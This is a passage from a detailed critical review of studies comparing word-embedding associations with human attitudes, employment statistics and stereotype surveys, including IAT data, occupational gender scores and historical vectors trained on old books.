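Project Implicit had also asked participants about their attitudes directly, using eleven explicit measures for each pair of concepts. These included how much participants liked each concept, their gut reactions to it and how they thought their culture regarded it. The valence model predicted these answers less well than it predicted D scores. Only three of the eleven results were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The highest R² was 0.13, for participants' beliefs about their culture's attitudes, which Bhatia and Walasek distinguish from personal preferences.

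The text scores also explained some of the variation in IAT results that participants' own answers did not. Stated preference alone predicted the average D scores with an R² of 0.24, and adding the valence model raised this to 0.41. When the regression included all eleven explicit measures, adding the model raised the adjusted R², which accounts for the number of predictors, from 0.26 to 0.37.

Bhatia and Walasek make a stronger claim from a factor analysis, which groups measures that vary together. It produced three groups: nine measures of personal attitudes, two measures of social or cultural attitudes, and the D scores with the valence model's predictions. They call this "unequivocal evidence" that language uniquely tracks implicit attitudes. The other figures make that hard to accept, because stated preference accounts for 24% of the variation in D scores and the valence model for 26%,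 a negligible difference with only 95 topics. The nine personal measures are largely rewordings of the same question, so they would tend to group together even if each were substantially related to the IAT.

It is also odd that a model trained on explicit judgements, the valence ratings people gave deliberately, predicts implicit attitudes better than explicit ones. Bhatia and Walasek argue that the two kinds of attitude agree on the rated words because those words are mostly uncontroversial. The two can differ on controversial concepts, where they argue that the vectors reflect the associations in language instead of what people are willing to report. Consistent with this explanation, their model predicted D scores better for topics on which participants felt strong cultural pressure to think a certain way, but the researchers had too few topics to test this explanation with a full causal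 model.

Charlesworth and Cunningham (2024) also found a difference between implicit and explicit attitudes in *Echoes of Culture*. They compared word embeddings of 55 topics, such as rich and poor people or love and money, with the attitudes of about 100,000 English speakers in the United States towards the same topics. In contemporary English, the embeddings were strongly related to implicitly measured attitudes but not to explicitly measured ones. Both projects include dogs and cats among their topics, so the two results may be less independent than they appear.

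Charlesworth and Cunningham then replaced contemporary English with text that their participants had mostly never read. Embeddings of books from the past 200 years, and of text in most of 53 other languages, still correlated strongly with the same Americans' implicit attitudes. This makes it less likely that the match depends on some quirk of the modern English web. The embeddings must be capturing preferences that are widespread and slow to change, at least for these topics, so a close match is not good evidence of whose attitudes a text records. Researchers would need to compare each language's vectors with the attitudes of its own speakers to learn whether vectors also capture attitudes particular to a population.

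The results for explicit attitudes are weak, but Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, found that embeddings on average closely mirror survey data on beliefs about kinds of people. A belief about what nurses or politicians are like is closer to shared knowledge than a personal taste for cats is. Whether a judgement is personal or shared may therefore matter as much as whether the measure is explicit or implicit. This would also explain why, of the eleven explicit measures in the Project Implicit data, beliefs about cultural attitudes were the most closely related to text.

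### Response times within one test

In 2024, Porshnev and colleagues examined whether vectors predict which words within the gender and careers IAT people find easy or hard to sort, which comparisons between topics cannot show. They used data from 802,070 people in the United States and Britain who took the test between 2005 and 2021. For each pair of stimuli, such as a name and a career word, they averaged the response times under the compatible and incompatible pairings, separately for each country. They expected faster responses for pairs whose words lay closer together in a language model.

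Long and rare words take longer to read whatever their associations, so the researchers started with a baseline regression that included word length in letters and syllables, word frequency and country. They then added the distances from one language model at a time and checked whether the predictions improved. They tested 663 variants of four kinds of model: n-gram models, which count words in short sequences; vectors built from counts, including GloVe; word2vec; and large language models, which are much bigger and generate text. The variants differed in their training text, the number of neighbouring words considered, the length of the vectors and the measure of distance. Adding the distances significantly improved on the baseline for 42.5% of the variants.

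*Modelling Implicit Bias in Gender–Career Associations* (Porshnev, Kiy and colleagues, 2026) is a longer version with 675 variants, most of them the same as before. The table compares the two papers. The correlations are between the models' distances and the average response times, ignoring sign.

| Kind of model | Mean correlation, 2024 | Mean correlation, 2026 | Improved on baseline, 2024 | Improved on baseline, 2026 |
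|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram | 0.179 | 0.177 | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Count vectors | 0.219 | 0.216 | 42.5% | 30.1% |
| word2vec | 0.209 | 0.208 | 42.8% | 31.4% |
| Large language models | 0.495 | 0.459 | 81.5% | 47.2% |

The 2026 paper gives an improvement rate of 48.24% for all models together. This is higher than the rate for any of the four kinds of model, so it cannot be right if those rates are correct. Weighted by the number of variants, the four rates imply about 33%. This is still well above the 5% that chance alone would produce on average, but the hundreds of variants are far from independent tests because they share training texts and methods.

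Large language models had the highest correlations on average, but word2vec variants dominated the ranking of how much each model improved the fit of a baseline of word length, frequency and country. They took eight of the top ten places in 2024 and nine in 2026. Models trained on 200 million words of British television subtitles did better on average than those trained on two billion words from British websites, so more text did not guarantee better results. Subtitles may resemble everyday speech more closely, though Porshnev and colleagues emphasise the quality of the text.

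To check the results, the researchers split the participants at random into two halves and ran the analysis on each. The models' correlations in one half almost perfectly matched those in the other (r > 0.99). With some 400,000 people per half, the average response times could hardly have differed much. Both halves sorted the same names and the same career and family words, so the check can't show whether other words would give similar results.

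The signs of the correlations are a more serious problem. Greater distance went with slower responses in most of the simpler models, as expected, but consistently went with faster responses in GloVe and the large language models. A model could therefore count as improving on the baseline even though its correlation with response time was the opposite of what the theory predicts. Yet GloVe's largest effect in the table of eight tests is for this same association between gender and careers. Evidently, a set of vectors can reproduce the average difference between men's and women's names while reversing the pattern across individual pairs.

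Porshnev and colleagues considered whether training to remove bias had altered the large language models, but GloVe had no such training. They then pointed out that people sort first names faster than common nouns and that large language models also separate names from nouns. This does not explain the reversal, because they report smaller distances for names, and smaller distances with faster responses would produce the expected sign. It does suggest another reason for caution, since the baseline did not include whether a stimulus was a name. A model could therefore improve on the baseline by separating names from nouns, without capturing anything about gender and careers.

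Distances between individual words can also reflect set phrases. In the GloVe vectors that Porshnev and colleagues used, "business" is closer to "family" than to "career", perhaps because "family business" is a common expression. WEAT reduces the effect of such phrases by averaging over several words, but a model of individual word pairs does not.

In *Testing for the Role of Linguistic Distributional Knowledge*, the same group (Porshnev, Wingfield and colleagues, 2026) later analysed individual responses instead of averages, using 4.7 million responses to the gender and career test from 42,849 people. They found that language models captured patterns in the responses, and that older methods such as word2vec generally did better than large language models. This approach keeps the variation between people and between trials that averaging removes, but the analysis still covers only one topic.

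## Do the vectors track who does a job or who people think does it?

The vector for "nurse" might lie close to words for women because most nurses are women, or because people think of nursing as women's work. The implicit association test cannot separate these explanations, since someone who knows that most nurses are women may pair "nurse" with women quickly for that reason alone. Researchers have compared vectors with both employment records and people's opinions about occupations. If the vectors follow the records where the two differ, they mainly reflect who does the job. If they follow the opinions, they contain something closer to a human concept.

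### Fifty occupations and fifty names

Caliskan and colleagues used WEFAT to score 50 occupations by how similar their GloVe vectors were to those of eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", relative to eight male ones. They then compared the scores with the percentage of women in each occupation, using 2015 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The correlation was 0.90, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 0.94, so the scores account for about 81% of the variation in those percentages.

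They count a vector as containing a fact if some algorithm can extract or predict the fact from it, which is a fairly lenient standard. The regression needs the real percentages to set its scale, so an occupation's score does not by itself correspond to any particular share of women. Correlation also ignores constant shifts, so the result could still be 0.90 if every occupation lay somewhat closer to the male words than its workforce warranted. The vectors therefore give the order of the occupations and roughly their spacing, but not the percentages.

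The list contains only occupations whose official titles the researchers could reduce to one word, so it is not a random sample. Some of these words, such as "plumber" and "hairdresser", describe a definite job, but others, such as "worker", "specialist" and "officer", cover jobs with very different workforces, and these vague words probably lowered the correlation. But the list also runs from plumbers, nearly all of whom are men, to dental hygienists, nearly all of whom are women, and this wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

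The same method worked for 50 first names that Americans give to both boys and girls, such as Kelly, Leslie and Shannon. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage of people with each name who were women in the 1990 census. Caliskan and colleagues suggest that the correlation was lower than for occupations because the census figures were old. Web text also comes from many countries, and "Jean", for example, is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in France.

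Most of what people believe about the sex of a typical Leslie presumably comes from the Leslies they have met or read about. The result for names therefore suggests that vectors can reflect a demographic fact just because writers call some Leslies "he" and others "she". The vector for "nurse" could reflect the share of nurses who are women in the same way, even if stereotypes contributed nothing.

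### A weaker match with other lists

Garg and colleagues used their distance-based measure to score the gender associations of 66 occupations in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, then compared the scores with each occupation's gender makeup in the 2015 workforce. They left out titles that specify a gender, such as "fireman". Gender makeup accounted for about half of the variation in the scores (r² = 0.499), and for somewhat more (0.595) among the 29 occupations they classed as professional. The relationship also held, less strongly, in vectors trained on text from earlier decades.

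The regression line passed close to zero for occupations with equal numbers of men and women. Garg and colleagues concluded that the vectors match the size of an occupation's gender gap as well as its direction. But according to their regression, an evenly split occupation is slightly closer to the male words, and an occupation is equally close to the male and female words when about 58% of its workers are women.

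With GloVe vectors, r² fell to 0.149 for web text and 0.105 for Wikipedia. Both results are statistically significant but far below the 0.81 that Caliskan and colleagues obtained from GloVe vectors of web text. The type of vector cannot be the whole explanation, because the occupations' gender scores in GloVe and word2vec correlated at 0.88 in the earlier study. The two studies also used different occupations, gender words and formulas, any of which could have contributed. The correlation of 0.90 therefore depends on the choices made in that study, and reasonable alternatives can give a much weaker one.

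Some occupations lay far from the regression line. "Nurse", "librarian" and "dancer" were closer to the female words than employment predicted, as one would expect if the vectors exaggerate a stereotype. But "sailor" and "judge" were also closer to the female words than predicted, and "secretary" was closer to the male words than predicted. News articles often use "secretary" for members of a government cabinet, which may explain its position.

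The match was weaker for ethnicity. Garg and colleagues measured how close 64 occupations were to common Hispanic or Asian surnames, relative to common white ones, and compared the results with the 2010 census. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers and 0.065 for Asian workers. "Official" and "secretary" were among the ten occupations closest to the Asian surnames, which may reflect news about governments in Asia rather than the American workforce.

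### Employment shares against stereotype ratings

To separate stereotypes from actual employment, Garg and colleagues used ratings that another team had collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants in the United States had judged how strongly each occupation is stereotypically associated with men or women. Across the 44 occupations that had ratings, employment figures and Google News vectors, the ratings accounted for 65.5% of the variation in the vector scores and the employment shares for 45.2%.

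The ratings and employment shares are closely related (r² = 0.537), so the next regression used both as predictors. The ratings remained highly significant (p < 0.00001), but the employment shares were no longer significant (p = 0.203). Garg and colleagues reported this result in the main text of a 2017 draft and moved it to the supplement in the published version. Together, the two predictors account for 66.9% of the variation, divided as follows based on the three regressions.

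| What can account for the variation in vector scores | Share |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 21.7% |
| Employment only | 1.4% |
| Either ratings or employment | 43.8% |
| Neither | 33.1% |

Garg and colleagues also tested whether the vectors and the ratings depart from employment in the same way. They calculated how much more female each occupation was in the vectors than its employment share predicted, did the same for the ratings, and correlated the two sets of differences. The draft gives a correlation of 0.65, whereas the published article gives 0.811. The published figure does not fit the article's own regressions. The square roots of their r² values are 0.809 for vectors and ratings, 0.672 for vectors and employment, and 0.733 for ratings and employment, which give

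r = (0.809 − 0.672 × 0.733) / √[(1 − 0.452)(1 − 0.537)] ≈ 0.63

The published 0.811 is probably a mistake, because it is almost the same as the correlation before any adjustment for employment. The corrected value, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.41 to 0.78, still supports the main finding that occupations people consider more female than expected from their workforce also tend to have vectors closer to those of words for women.

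This shows only that the departures from what employment predicts follow a pattern, and that people's ratings follow a similar one. It does not establish the article's broader claim that the language of the news is "even more biased" than employment can explain. The differences in a regression like this average zero by construction, so they cannot reveal an overall exaggeration.

The ratings added a good deal to the regression even after employment was included, which suggests that the vectors contain some of what people believe about occupations and are not simply a tally of who does which job. But the case is weaker than the two p-values make it look. People's beliefs about occupations mostly agree with the facts, so most of the variation that the regression explains could be due to either predictor. Once the ratings are held constant, the correlation between employment and the vectors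 is about 0.20, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.47, so employment could still make a moderate independent contribution. A direct test of whether the ratings fit better than the employment shares gives a borderline p-value of about 0.047.

The comparison also favours the ratings because of measurement error. Participants rated the same words that the vectors represent, but the employment figures describe official categories that the researchers had to match to words by hand, counting chemists, for example, as both "chemist" and "scientist". The figures also describe the American workforce in 2015, while the news articles came from other years. These mismatches make employment a worse predictor than it should be. When a regression includes two related predictors, the one measured with less error can appear to explain most of the result even if the other is the real cause.

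The ratings also partly reflect who does each job. People who rate nursing as female have usually met nurses, and their impressions may match the nurses who appear in the news better than a national statistic does. A more decisive test would need many occupations whose gender makeup people clearly misjudge, and the 44 ordinary occupations probably include too few.

### Surveys about gender, class and race

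Techno music is a clearer case of conflict between fact and association. Black musicians in Detroit helped create it in the 1980s, but most Americans do not think of it as Black music. Kozlowski and colleagues found that techno fell towards the white end of a racial scale in both survey responses and Google News vectors. The vectors evidently follow the current association rather than the history. But they could still reflect a present-day fact if most techno musicians in the news are white.

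Techno was one of 59 words in their survey, which also covered occupations, foods, clothing, vehicles, sports and first names. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate each word from 0 to 100 on three scales: feminine to masculine, working class to upper class, and white to African American. They then correlated the average ratings with the words' positions on matching axes in four sets of vectors.

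| Vectors | Gender | Class | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, word2vec | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Web text, GloVe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia, fastText | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Google Books, word2vec | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

The correlations for gender are high in all four sets, so the match is not limited to news. The correlations for class are moderate, and those for race vary widely. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that the book collection did poorly on race because it contains many technical and scientific works, which seldom mention race.

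The results for occupations are more uneven. For every pair of occupations that participants had rated clearly differently, Kozlowski and colleagues checked whether the Google News vectors gave the same order. The order matched for 91.7% of the pairs on gender, 53.2% on class and 36.1% on race, where guessing would give about 50%. The failure on class is surprising, since a person's job is one of the main signs of class. The class axis ordered every such pair of music genres correctly, and 96.4% of the pairs of sports. Perhaps an axis based on contrasts such as "expensive" and "inexpensive" works better for things people buy than for jobs. A strong result for gender does not mean that the vectors contain people's other beliefs about an occupation.

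Joseph and Morgan examined why some beliefs are easier than others to recover from word vectors. They asked 247 people about 57 kinds of person, including doctors, bullies, mothers and senators, and analyzed the answers for 56. The questions covered 17 dimensions: how good, powerful and active such people are, their age and gender, what percentage belong to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and how strongly they bring to mind seven institutions, such as medicine and the family. They compared these answers and three older sets of survey data with the positions of words in twelve public sets of vectors, measured in several ways.

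The average correlation was 0.32, which is modest for a paper that describes the match as close. The average combines good and bad methods, but the choice of dimension mattered more than the choice of method. Associations with institutions matched best, gender also did well, and race did poorly. No set of vectors was best overall, and nine of the twelve gave the highest correlation on at least one dimension. The choice of words at the ends of the axis usually made little difference, but the correlation fell by about 0.5 when the researchers built the gender axis from the wording of their survey scale instead of "he" and "she".

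The vectors match the survey better on some dimensions than on others mostly because the survey answers vary more on those dimensions. Across dimensions, the variance of the average answers correlated at 0.91 with how well the vectors matched the survey. If people think nearly all the groups on a list have a similar racial make-up, the vectors have few differences to reproduce. The list of people also made gender unusually easy to match, because it included twelve words such as "mother", "boy" and "lady" that specify a gender by definition. The vectors can match the survey on these words without reflecting any stereotypes. Joseph and Morgan point out that with a list of heavily racialized but ungendered words, the vectors might match the survey better on race than on gender.

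They also checked individual beliefs, such as people's estimates of a typical boy's age. For each belief, they counted how often the vectors ranked the word correctly against words that participants had placed clearly above or below it. The vectors were right in 74.9% of cases, although this figure uses the best method for each dimension, which the researchers chose after seeing the results. Accuracy was almost perfect for extreme beliefs and much less predictable for those near the middle. Participants thought that 47.3% of criminals and 42.4% of thugs were Black, the two highest figures for any group, and the vectors ranked both words perfectly on that dimension. The vectors did much worse on "liberal", although it was similar to those two words in the other respects the researchers considered, such as word frequency.

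Vectors are therefore a fairly reliable guide to strong beliefs that most people share. This limits what the occupation results can show, because most jobs that almost everyone associates with one gender are also done mainly by that gender. The vectors are most accurate where fact and belief are hardest to tell apart.

### Gender gaps between places

Another approach is to compare places, since the same words can have different associations in different populations. Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019), in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*, trained separate vectors for each of 99 countries, the 50 US states and Washington, D.C., using English-language tweets from 2018. They measured how close sets of words on a theme were to female words relative to male ones, and compared the results with statistics on gender inequality.

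In countries where words such as "parliament" and "minister" were closer to the female words, women tended to have more political power (R² = 0.28). This could simply reflect who holds office, because people would write "she" near "minister" more often in a country with more female ministers. The strongest result in the United States is harder to explain that way. In states where words such as "dangerous" and "toxic" were closer to the female words, women earned less relative to men (R² = 0.51). Friedman and colleagues suggest that men may assert dominance where they feel their masculinity is threatened, but states also differ in income, industry and politics, which could affect both pay and language.

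The R² values are probably too high. For each combination of theme and statistic, the program could use a fifth of the places to pick the most predictive words, and it then calculated R² on all the places, including that fifth. The published results cover more than 200 combinations, so some high values would be likely even without a real relationship. R² for four random sets of words never exceeded 0.09, so the procedure alone is unlikely to have produced the strongest results. However, no theme in the international results had an R² above 0.04 with equality of pay, so the American finding on pay did not recur there. Many of the countries are also not English-speaking, and the people there who tweet in English may be quite unlike their neighbours. The study has no survey of attitudes in each place, so it cannot test whether the vectors follow local beliefs more closely than local conditions.

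## Can vectors trained on old texts recover the attitudes of their time?

Researchers can compare decades in the same way as countries or states, by training separate vectors on the text of each. Historians cannot give an implicit association test to the readers of 1910, so vectors that recovered those readers' attitudes would be valuable to them. Such vectors would also be good evidence that text carries the associations of the people who wrote it. To show this, researchers must find that vectors from an old text match the attitudes of their own time better than those of other times, because Charlesworth and Cunningham found that vectors from 200 years of books correlate with the implicit attitudes of present-day Americans.

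### One set of vectors for each decade

Most of this research uses HistWords, a public set of word vectors that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky released in 2016. They split two collections of digitized text by decade of publication and ran word2vec separately on each decade. The larger collection, Google Books, comes mainly from university libraries. Its English part has about 850 billion words published between 1800 and 1999, according to *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings* (Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji, 2022). The smaller one, the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA), has just over 400 million words, or roughly 20 million per decade, but its mix of fiction, news and other non-fiction stays similar from decade to decade.

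Word2vec starts from arbitrary vectors, so the 300 numbers for "broadcast" in the 1950s have no direct relation to the 300 numbers for the same word in the 1990s. To measure how far the word moved from farming, where it meant scattering seed, to radio and television, a researcher must first rotate one decade's vectors until they line up as well as possible with the other's. Association scores don't need this step. They use only cosines between vectors from the same decade, and a rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. If Q is the matrix that performs the rotation and u and v are two vectors, then

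(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

The score for "nurse" in the 1950s is therefore the same before and after alignment, and a researcher can compare it directly with the score for the 1990s.

However, a larger corpus or a different mix of texts can raise or lower all the cosines in a decade, along with the gaps between them. A score could then fall even if nobody's attitudes had changed. The historical results therefore need to be checked against evidence outside the texts.

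### Occupations from 1910 to 1990

Garg and colleagues compared the gender scores of occupations in the COHA vectors with US census figures for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. For each decade, the table shows how much women's employment accounted for the variation in scores, and what score the regression gives to an occupation with equal numbers of men and women. A negative score means the occupation is closer to the male words.

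| Decade | r² with employment | Score of an evenly split occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.233 | −0.042 |
| 1920s | 0.224 | −0.045 |
| 1930s | 0.287 | −0.031 |
| 1940s | 0.205 | −0.036 |
| 1950s | 0.210 | −0.049 |
| 1960s | 0.282 | −0.043 |
| 1970s | 0.183 | −0.034 |
| 1980s | 0.257 | −0.034 |
| 1990s | 0.123 | −0.028 |

All nine relationships are statistically significant, but even the strongest is well below the 0.499 that Garg and colleagues found in vectors of recent news. The weakest is for the 1990s, although the amount of text generally grows over time. Some individual results are wrong as a record of employment. "Dentist" is among the ten occupations closest to the female words in seven of the nine decades, and "sailor" in three. A novel in which a woman visits the dentist puts "dentist" near "she" even if the dentist is a man.

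From the 1950s to the 1990s, the occupations' average score moved steadily towards zero as women's share of those jobs rose. Garg and colleagues argue that a given score corresponds to about the same share of women in any decade. As evidence, they report that a single regression for all decades had an r² of 0.236 and that adding a separate term for each decade raised it only to 0.298.

With 638 observations, however, that improvement is far larger than chance would normally produce (p < 0.0001 on a standard F test). It also matters in practice, because an evenly split occupation scored about 0.020 higher in the 1990s than in the 1950s. In the single regression, that difference corresponds to about 40 percentage points in women's share of workers. Women's share of the American workforce actually rose much less over those decades. Either writers' associations changed faster than employment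 did, or the vectors changed for some technical reason, and census figures cannot show which.

### Adjectives and the surveys that survive

Adjectives come closer to attitudes than occupations do, since the census doesn't record traits such as charm. Garg and colleagues scored how strongly several hundred adjectives were associated with women or men in each decade, then correlated each decade's scores with those of every other decade. The decades fell into two blocks, with the sharpest break between the 1960s and 1970s (p < 0.0001), a shift they link to the women's movement.

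The date of the break depends on the algorithm. With vectors from singular value decomposition, a method that compresses a table of word counts, the largest break in the same texts falls between the 1970s and 1980s. Either date is compatible with the influence of the women's movement, but so are several others, which makes the timing weak evidence of a cause.

Few human ratings are available for checking the adjective scores. Psychologists published ratings in 1977 and 1990 of how strongly people associated 300 adjectives with men or women, and 230 of these adjectives were common enough in COHA to use. In their main text, Garg and colleagues report an r² of at least 0.095 between the ratings and the vectors from the corresponding decades. In their supplement, they report 0.095 for the 1990s but only 0.062 for the 1970s, from regressions that also include word frequency. These are equivalent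 to correlations of about 0.31 and 0.25. The vectors therefore reflect people's attitudes weakly and miss most of the variation in ratings between adjectives.

To study ethnic stereotypes, Garg and colleagues used surveys from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Princeton students chose the traits they considered typical of ten ethnic and national groups. They analysed only the answers about Chinese people, because Chinese surnames are distinctive and occur often enough in the text. The more students chose a trait, such as "industrious" or "superstitious", the closer it tended to be to Chinese surnames in the vectors of that decade (r² = 0.146, p = 0.023). The 35 data points are repeated measurements of only 15 traits, so the p-value is probably too low.

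Comparing changes over time is a more relevant test, since a stereotype that lasted throughout the century would produce a match in any decade. Across the twelve traits scored in both 1933 and 1969, the change in the students' answers accounted for 47.2% of the variation in how the vectors changed. This is the best evidence in the article that old vectors follow the attitudes of their own time. But with so few traits, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.69 runs from 0.19 to 0.90. The regression errors are also strongly skewed, which suggests that one or two traits lie far from the line and could strongly influence the result.

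The earliest of these surveys dates from 1933, so they can't be used to check the ethnic associations of the 1910s and 1920s. The adjectives closest to Asian surnames in the 1910s include "barbaric" and "monstrous", which look like stereotypes of the period, but also "transparent", which does not.

### Gender in books since 1800

Jones, Amin and colleagues (2020), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, used Google Books vectors going back to 1800. They took eight words each for careers, family, science and the arts from earlier IATs and calculated each list's average association score, with male and female words as the attributes. Overall, careers and science were closer to the male words, and family and the arts to the female ones. The average size of the four scores fell from 0.054 to 0.019 over two centuries.

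The method could exaggerate the decline in two ways. First, the average ignores the direction of each score, so random error tends to increase it, and this error is probably largest in the earliest decades, which have the least text. Second, the science list includes "Einstein" and "NASA", which had no scientific meaning in the books of 1800. The trends in the individual scores are more reliable because they keep the direction. All four scores moved towards zero, though the trend for science was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

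Jones and colleagues then examined the male and female similarities separately. Female words had moved closer to career words, and male words had moved closer to family words. The similarity of female words to family words and of male words to career words had not changed significantly. They concluded that each gender had become associated with a new domain in books while keeping its association with the old one.

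Bhatia and Bhatia (2021), in *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, explain why separate trends of this kind are hard to interpret. If writers begin to use a trait word less for people and more for objects, its similarity to "man" and "woman" will fall without any change in stereotypes. Subtracting one similarity from the other removes the drift they share. Bhatia and Bhatia also tried separate trends for feminine traits, using three psychological scales. The traits tended to move away from women on one scale, closer to both sexes on another and away from both on the third.

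Their preregistered main analysis therefore used the relative measure. It covered trait words from the same three masculinity and femininity scales in the COHA vectors of the 1910s to the 1990s. In every decade and on every scale, masculine traits were on average closer than feminine traits to the male words, relative to the female words. On the Bem Sex-Role Inventory, a standard questionnaire, the regression implies that this gap narrowed by roughly two thirds over the period. The narrowing was less certain on the second scale and not significant on the third. Most of the narrowing came from feminine traits such as "gentle" and "sympathetic", while masculine traits such as "dominant" hardly changed.

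Some human evidence shows the same pattern. Bhatia and Bhatia cite reviews of questionnaires in which the gap between women's and men's femininity scores had shrunk since the 1970s, with no corresponding change in masculinity. But they also cite an analysis of American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018 in which people increasingly saw women as communal (warm and caring), which seems to contradict the vectors, where feminine traits became less specific to women. Because the human studies disagree, agreement with some of them is only modest support for the vectors.

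Results from historical vectors also differ between studies. Garg and colleagues found that words for competence, such as "logical" and "intelligent", moved towards women by 0.005 per decade between the 1960s and 1990s. Bhatia and Bhatia, using a different word list, found no significant trend for competence over the whole period from the 1910s. They also found no significant gender difference between science and the humanities in COHA, although Jones and colleagues had found that science was closer to the male words than the arts were in Google Books. The overall decline in gender associations appears in both collections, but more specific findings depend on the words, the years and the corpus.

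### Changing traits and lasting valence

A group can acquire new stereotypes without becoming more or less liked. Charlesworth and colleagues separated these changes for 14 social groups, including rich and poor people, old and young people, and six racial or national groups. They represented each group by a list of labels and calculated the labels' mean cosine similarity to about 600 traits in each decade from 1800 to 1999. They subtracted the figure for a comparison group, such as white people for the Irish, and ranked the traits by the difference. Because the ranking covers hundreds of traits, the researchers did not have to guess in advance which stereotypes a group would have.

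At least half of the top traits changed from one decade to the next, whether the researchers counted the top 10 or the top 50. The change was greatest for racial, ethnic and national groups. To measure valence, the researchers used ratings from earlier research of how positive or negative each top trait is, and averaged them. These averages generally changed little over the two centuries. When a group's unflattering traits dropped out of the ranking, other unflattering traits usually replaced them.

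Random error may explain part of this contrast. Small errors can reorder a ranking of 600 traits, so some turnover would occur even if nothing had changed, but they largely cancel out in an average. Training two sets of vectors on separate halves of one decade's books would show how much turnover to expect from error alone. The valence ratings are also modern, so if people's feelings about a trait have changed since 1800, its rating is wrong for the early decades.

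The stable valence also conflicts with what people say in surveys. In 1933, 75% of the Princeton students described Black Americans as lazy and 84% as superstitious. By 2000–2007, the figures were 11% and 3%. Participants in the later surveys were reluctant to report any stereotypes, so books may preserve negative associations that people no longer admit to. But books also describe the past. When Charlesworth and colleagues extended the analysis to about 14,000 words, many of the words closest to the labels for Black people concerned enslavement. Both histories that condemn slavery and texts that defend it produce this association.

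### People who lived through the change

Older people learned many of their words decades ago, so vectors trained on text from those decades might match older people's minds better than young people's. Cain and Ryskin (2025), in *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change*, tested this in two studies. The first used a large public collection of word associations from 2011 to 2018, in which participants gave up to three responses to words such as "couple". Cain and Ryskin used these responses to estimate how similar 6,886 words were to one another for people aged 20–35, 35–50 and 50–90, then correlated the estimates with cosine similarities in each decade's vectors.

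All three age groups' responses best matched the vectors trained on 1990s texts. With the vectors from the largest corpus, the correlation for the oldest group was 0.24 for the 1990s and 0.22 for the 1900s. For the youngest group, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.25. The differences between decades are small, and the human data were noisy. When the researchers split each age group's responses into random halves, the similarities from the two halves correlated at only about 0.2 to 0.4.

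For the second study, Cain and Ryskin used the vectors to select 150 words that had apparently changed in meaning between the 1950s and 1990s, such as "icon" and "broadcast", and 150 that had not, such as "daughter". They asked 730 people aged 18–33 and 654 people aged 63–92 how closely each word was related to its nearest neighbours in the 1950s vectors, to its nearest neighbours in the 1990s vectors, and to unrelated words. For "icon", the neighbours included "brahma" in the 1950s and "click" in the 1990s. Both age groups judged the changed words to be closer to their 1990s neighbours, by almost the same margin (0.96 for older people and 0.92 for younger ones, on the scale of the statistical model).

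People evidently keep updating their sense of what words mean, so researchers cannot validate vectors from the 1950s by testing people who were alive then and must rely on measurements made at the time. The experiment was not a very demanding test, though, because the older participants were 68 on average, and most were small children in the 1950s or not yet born.

It also concerned the relatedness of words, and attitudes may change more slowly. Jones and colleagues point to a study of 2.5 million online IAT sessions in which gender stereotypes were strongest among older adults and weakest among younger ones. This fits the decline they found in books, but comparing age groups at one time cannot show whether older adults differ because they grew up in an earlier period or because they are older.

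### Changes in the text that imitate changes in attitude

Historical vectors can also change because the mix of texts changes. For example, Google Books contains more scientific works in recent decades, and these rarely describe people as gentle. Charlesworth and colleagues address this by repeating their analysis with COHA, which keeps its mix of genres fairly constant, and report similar results. However, the mix of authors can still change within each genre. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that gender associations could have weakened because new kinds of people began to publish, even if nobody changed their mind.

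Events can have a similar effect. Garg and colleagues found that, in vectors trained on the New York Times, words about Islam moved closer to words about terrorism after the attacks on the World Trade Center in 1993 and 2001. Reports of the attacks would produce that result even if the reporters' attitudes towards Muslims stayed the same.

Words also acquire new senses. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study of New York Times articles in which the vectors for "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955 because writers gradually stopped using "social equality" as a euphemism in connection with racial segregation. A reader who did not know this might conclude that Americans had lost interest in equality.

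Charlesworth and colleagues tried to avoid such errors by choosing groups with reasonably stable labels, and found that adding or removing a single label made little difference. That test addresses the risk of one ambiguous word, but not of a change in the meaning of most labels in a list. Fat people were among the most positively described groups in their data, largely because fatness suggested prosperity and good humour in the early decades. It is hard to tell how much of this reflects a different attitude to fat people and how much reflects a different use of the word.

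Early text is also scarce, and switching to the smaller COHA worsens the shortage. Cain and Ryskin note that COHA vectors detected 87.5% of a set of known changes in meaning, compared with 100% for vectors from the full Google Books collection. Garg and colleagues address the scarcity by showing that the vectors within each group of words, such as Asian surnames, are about as scattered in the early decades as in the later ones, except for Russian surnames. This makes it less likely that growing amounts of text caused the trends, but vectors can be equally scattered in two decades and still be wrong in one of them.

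The words that appeared to change in Cain and Ryskin's experiment show how serious such errors can be. People rated how related words were to their 1990s neighbours, and on the scale of the experiment's statistical model, the average was 4.33 for unchanged words but only 1.15 for changed words. For the changed words, these ratings had almost no correlation with the cosines in the 1990s vectors from the full Google Books collection (0.03, compared with 0.32 for unchanged words). If the vectors had captured the new meanings well, people should have recognised more of these neighbours as related. The changed words were also rarer, and a rare word's vector is poorly determined, so it can move from one decade to the next even if the word's meaning stays the same.

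Hamilton and colleagues had reported that rare words change meaning faster than common ones. In *Outta Control* (2017), Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman shuffled texts across time periods, which removes any real historical change, and still found much of the same pattern. Some of the apparent change in meaning was therefore an artifact of word frequency.

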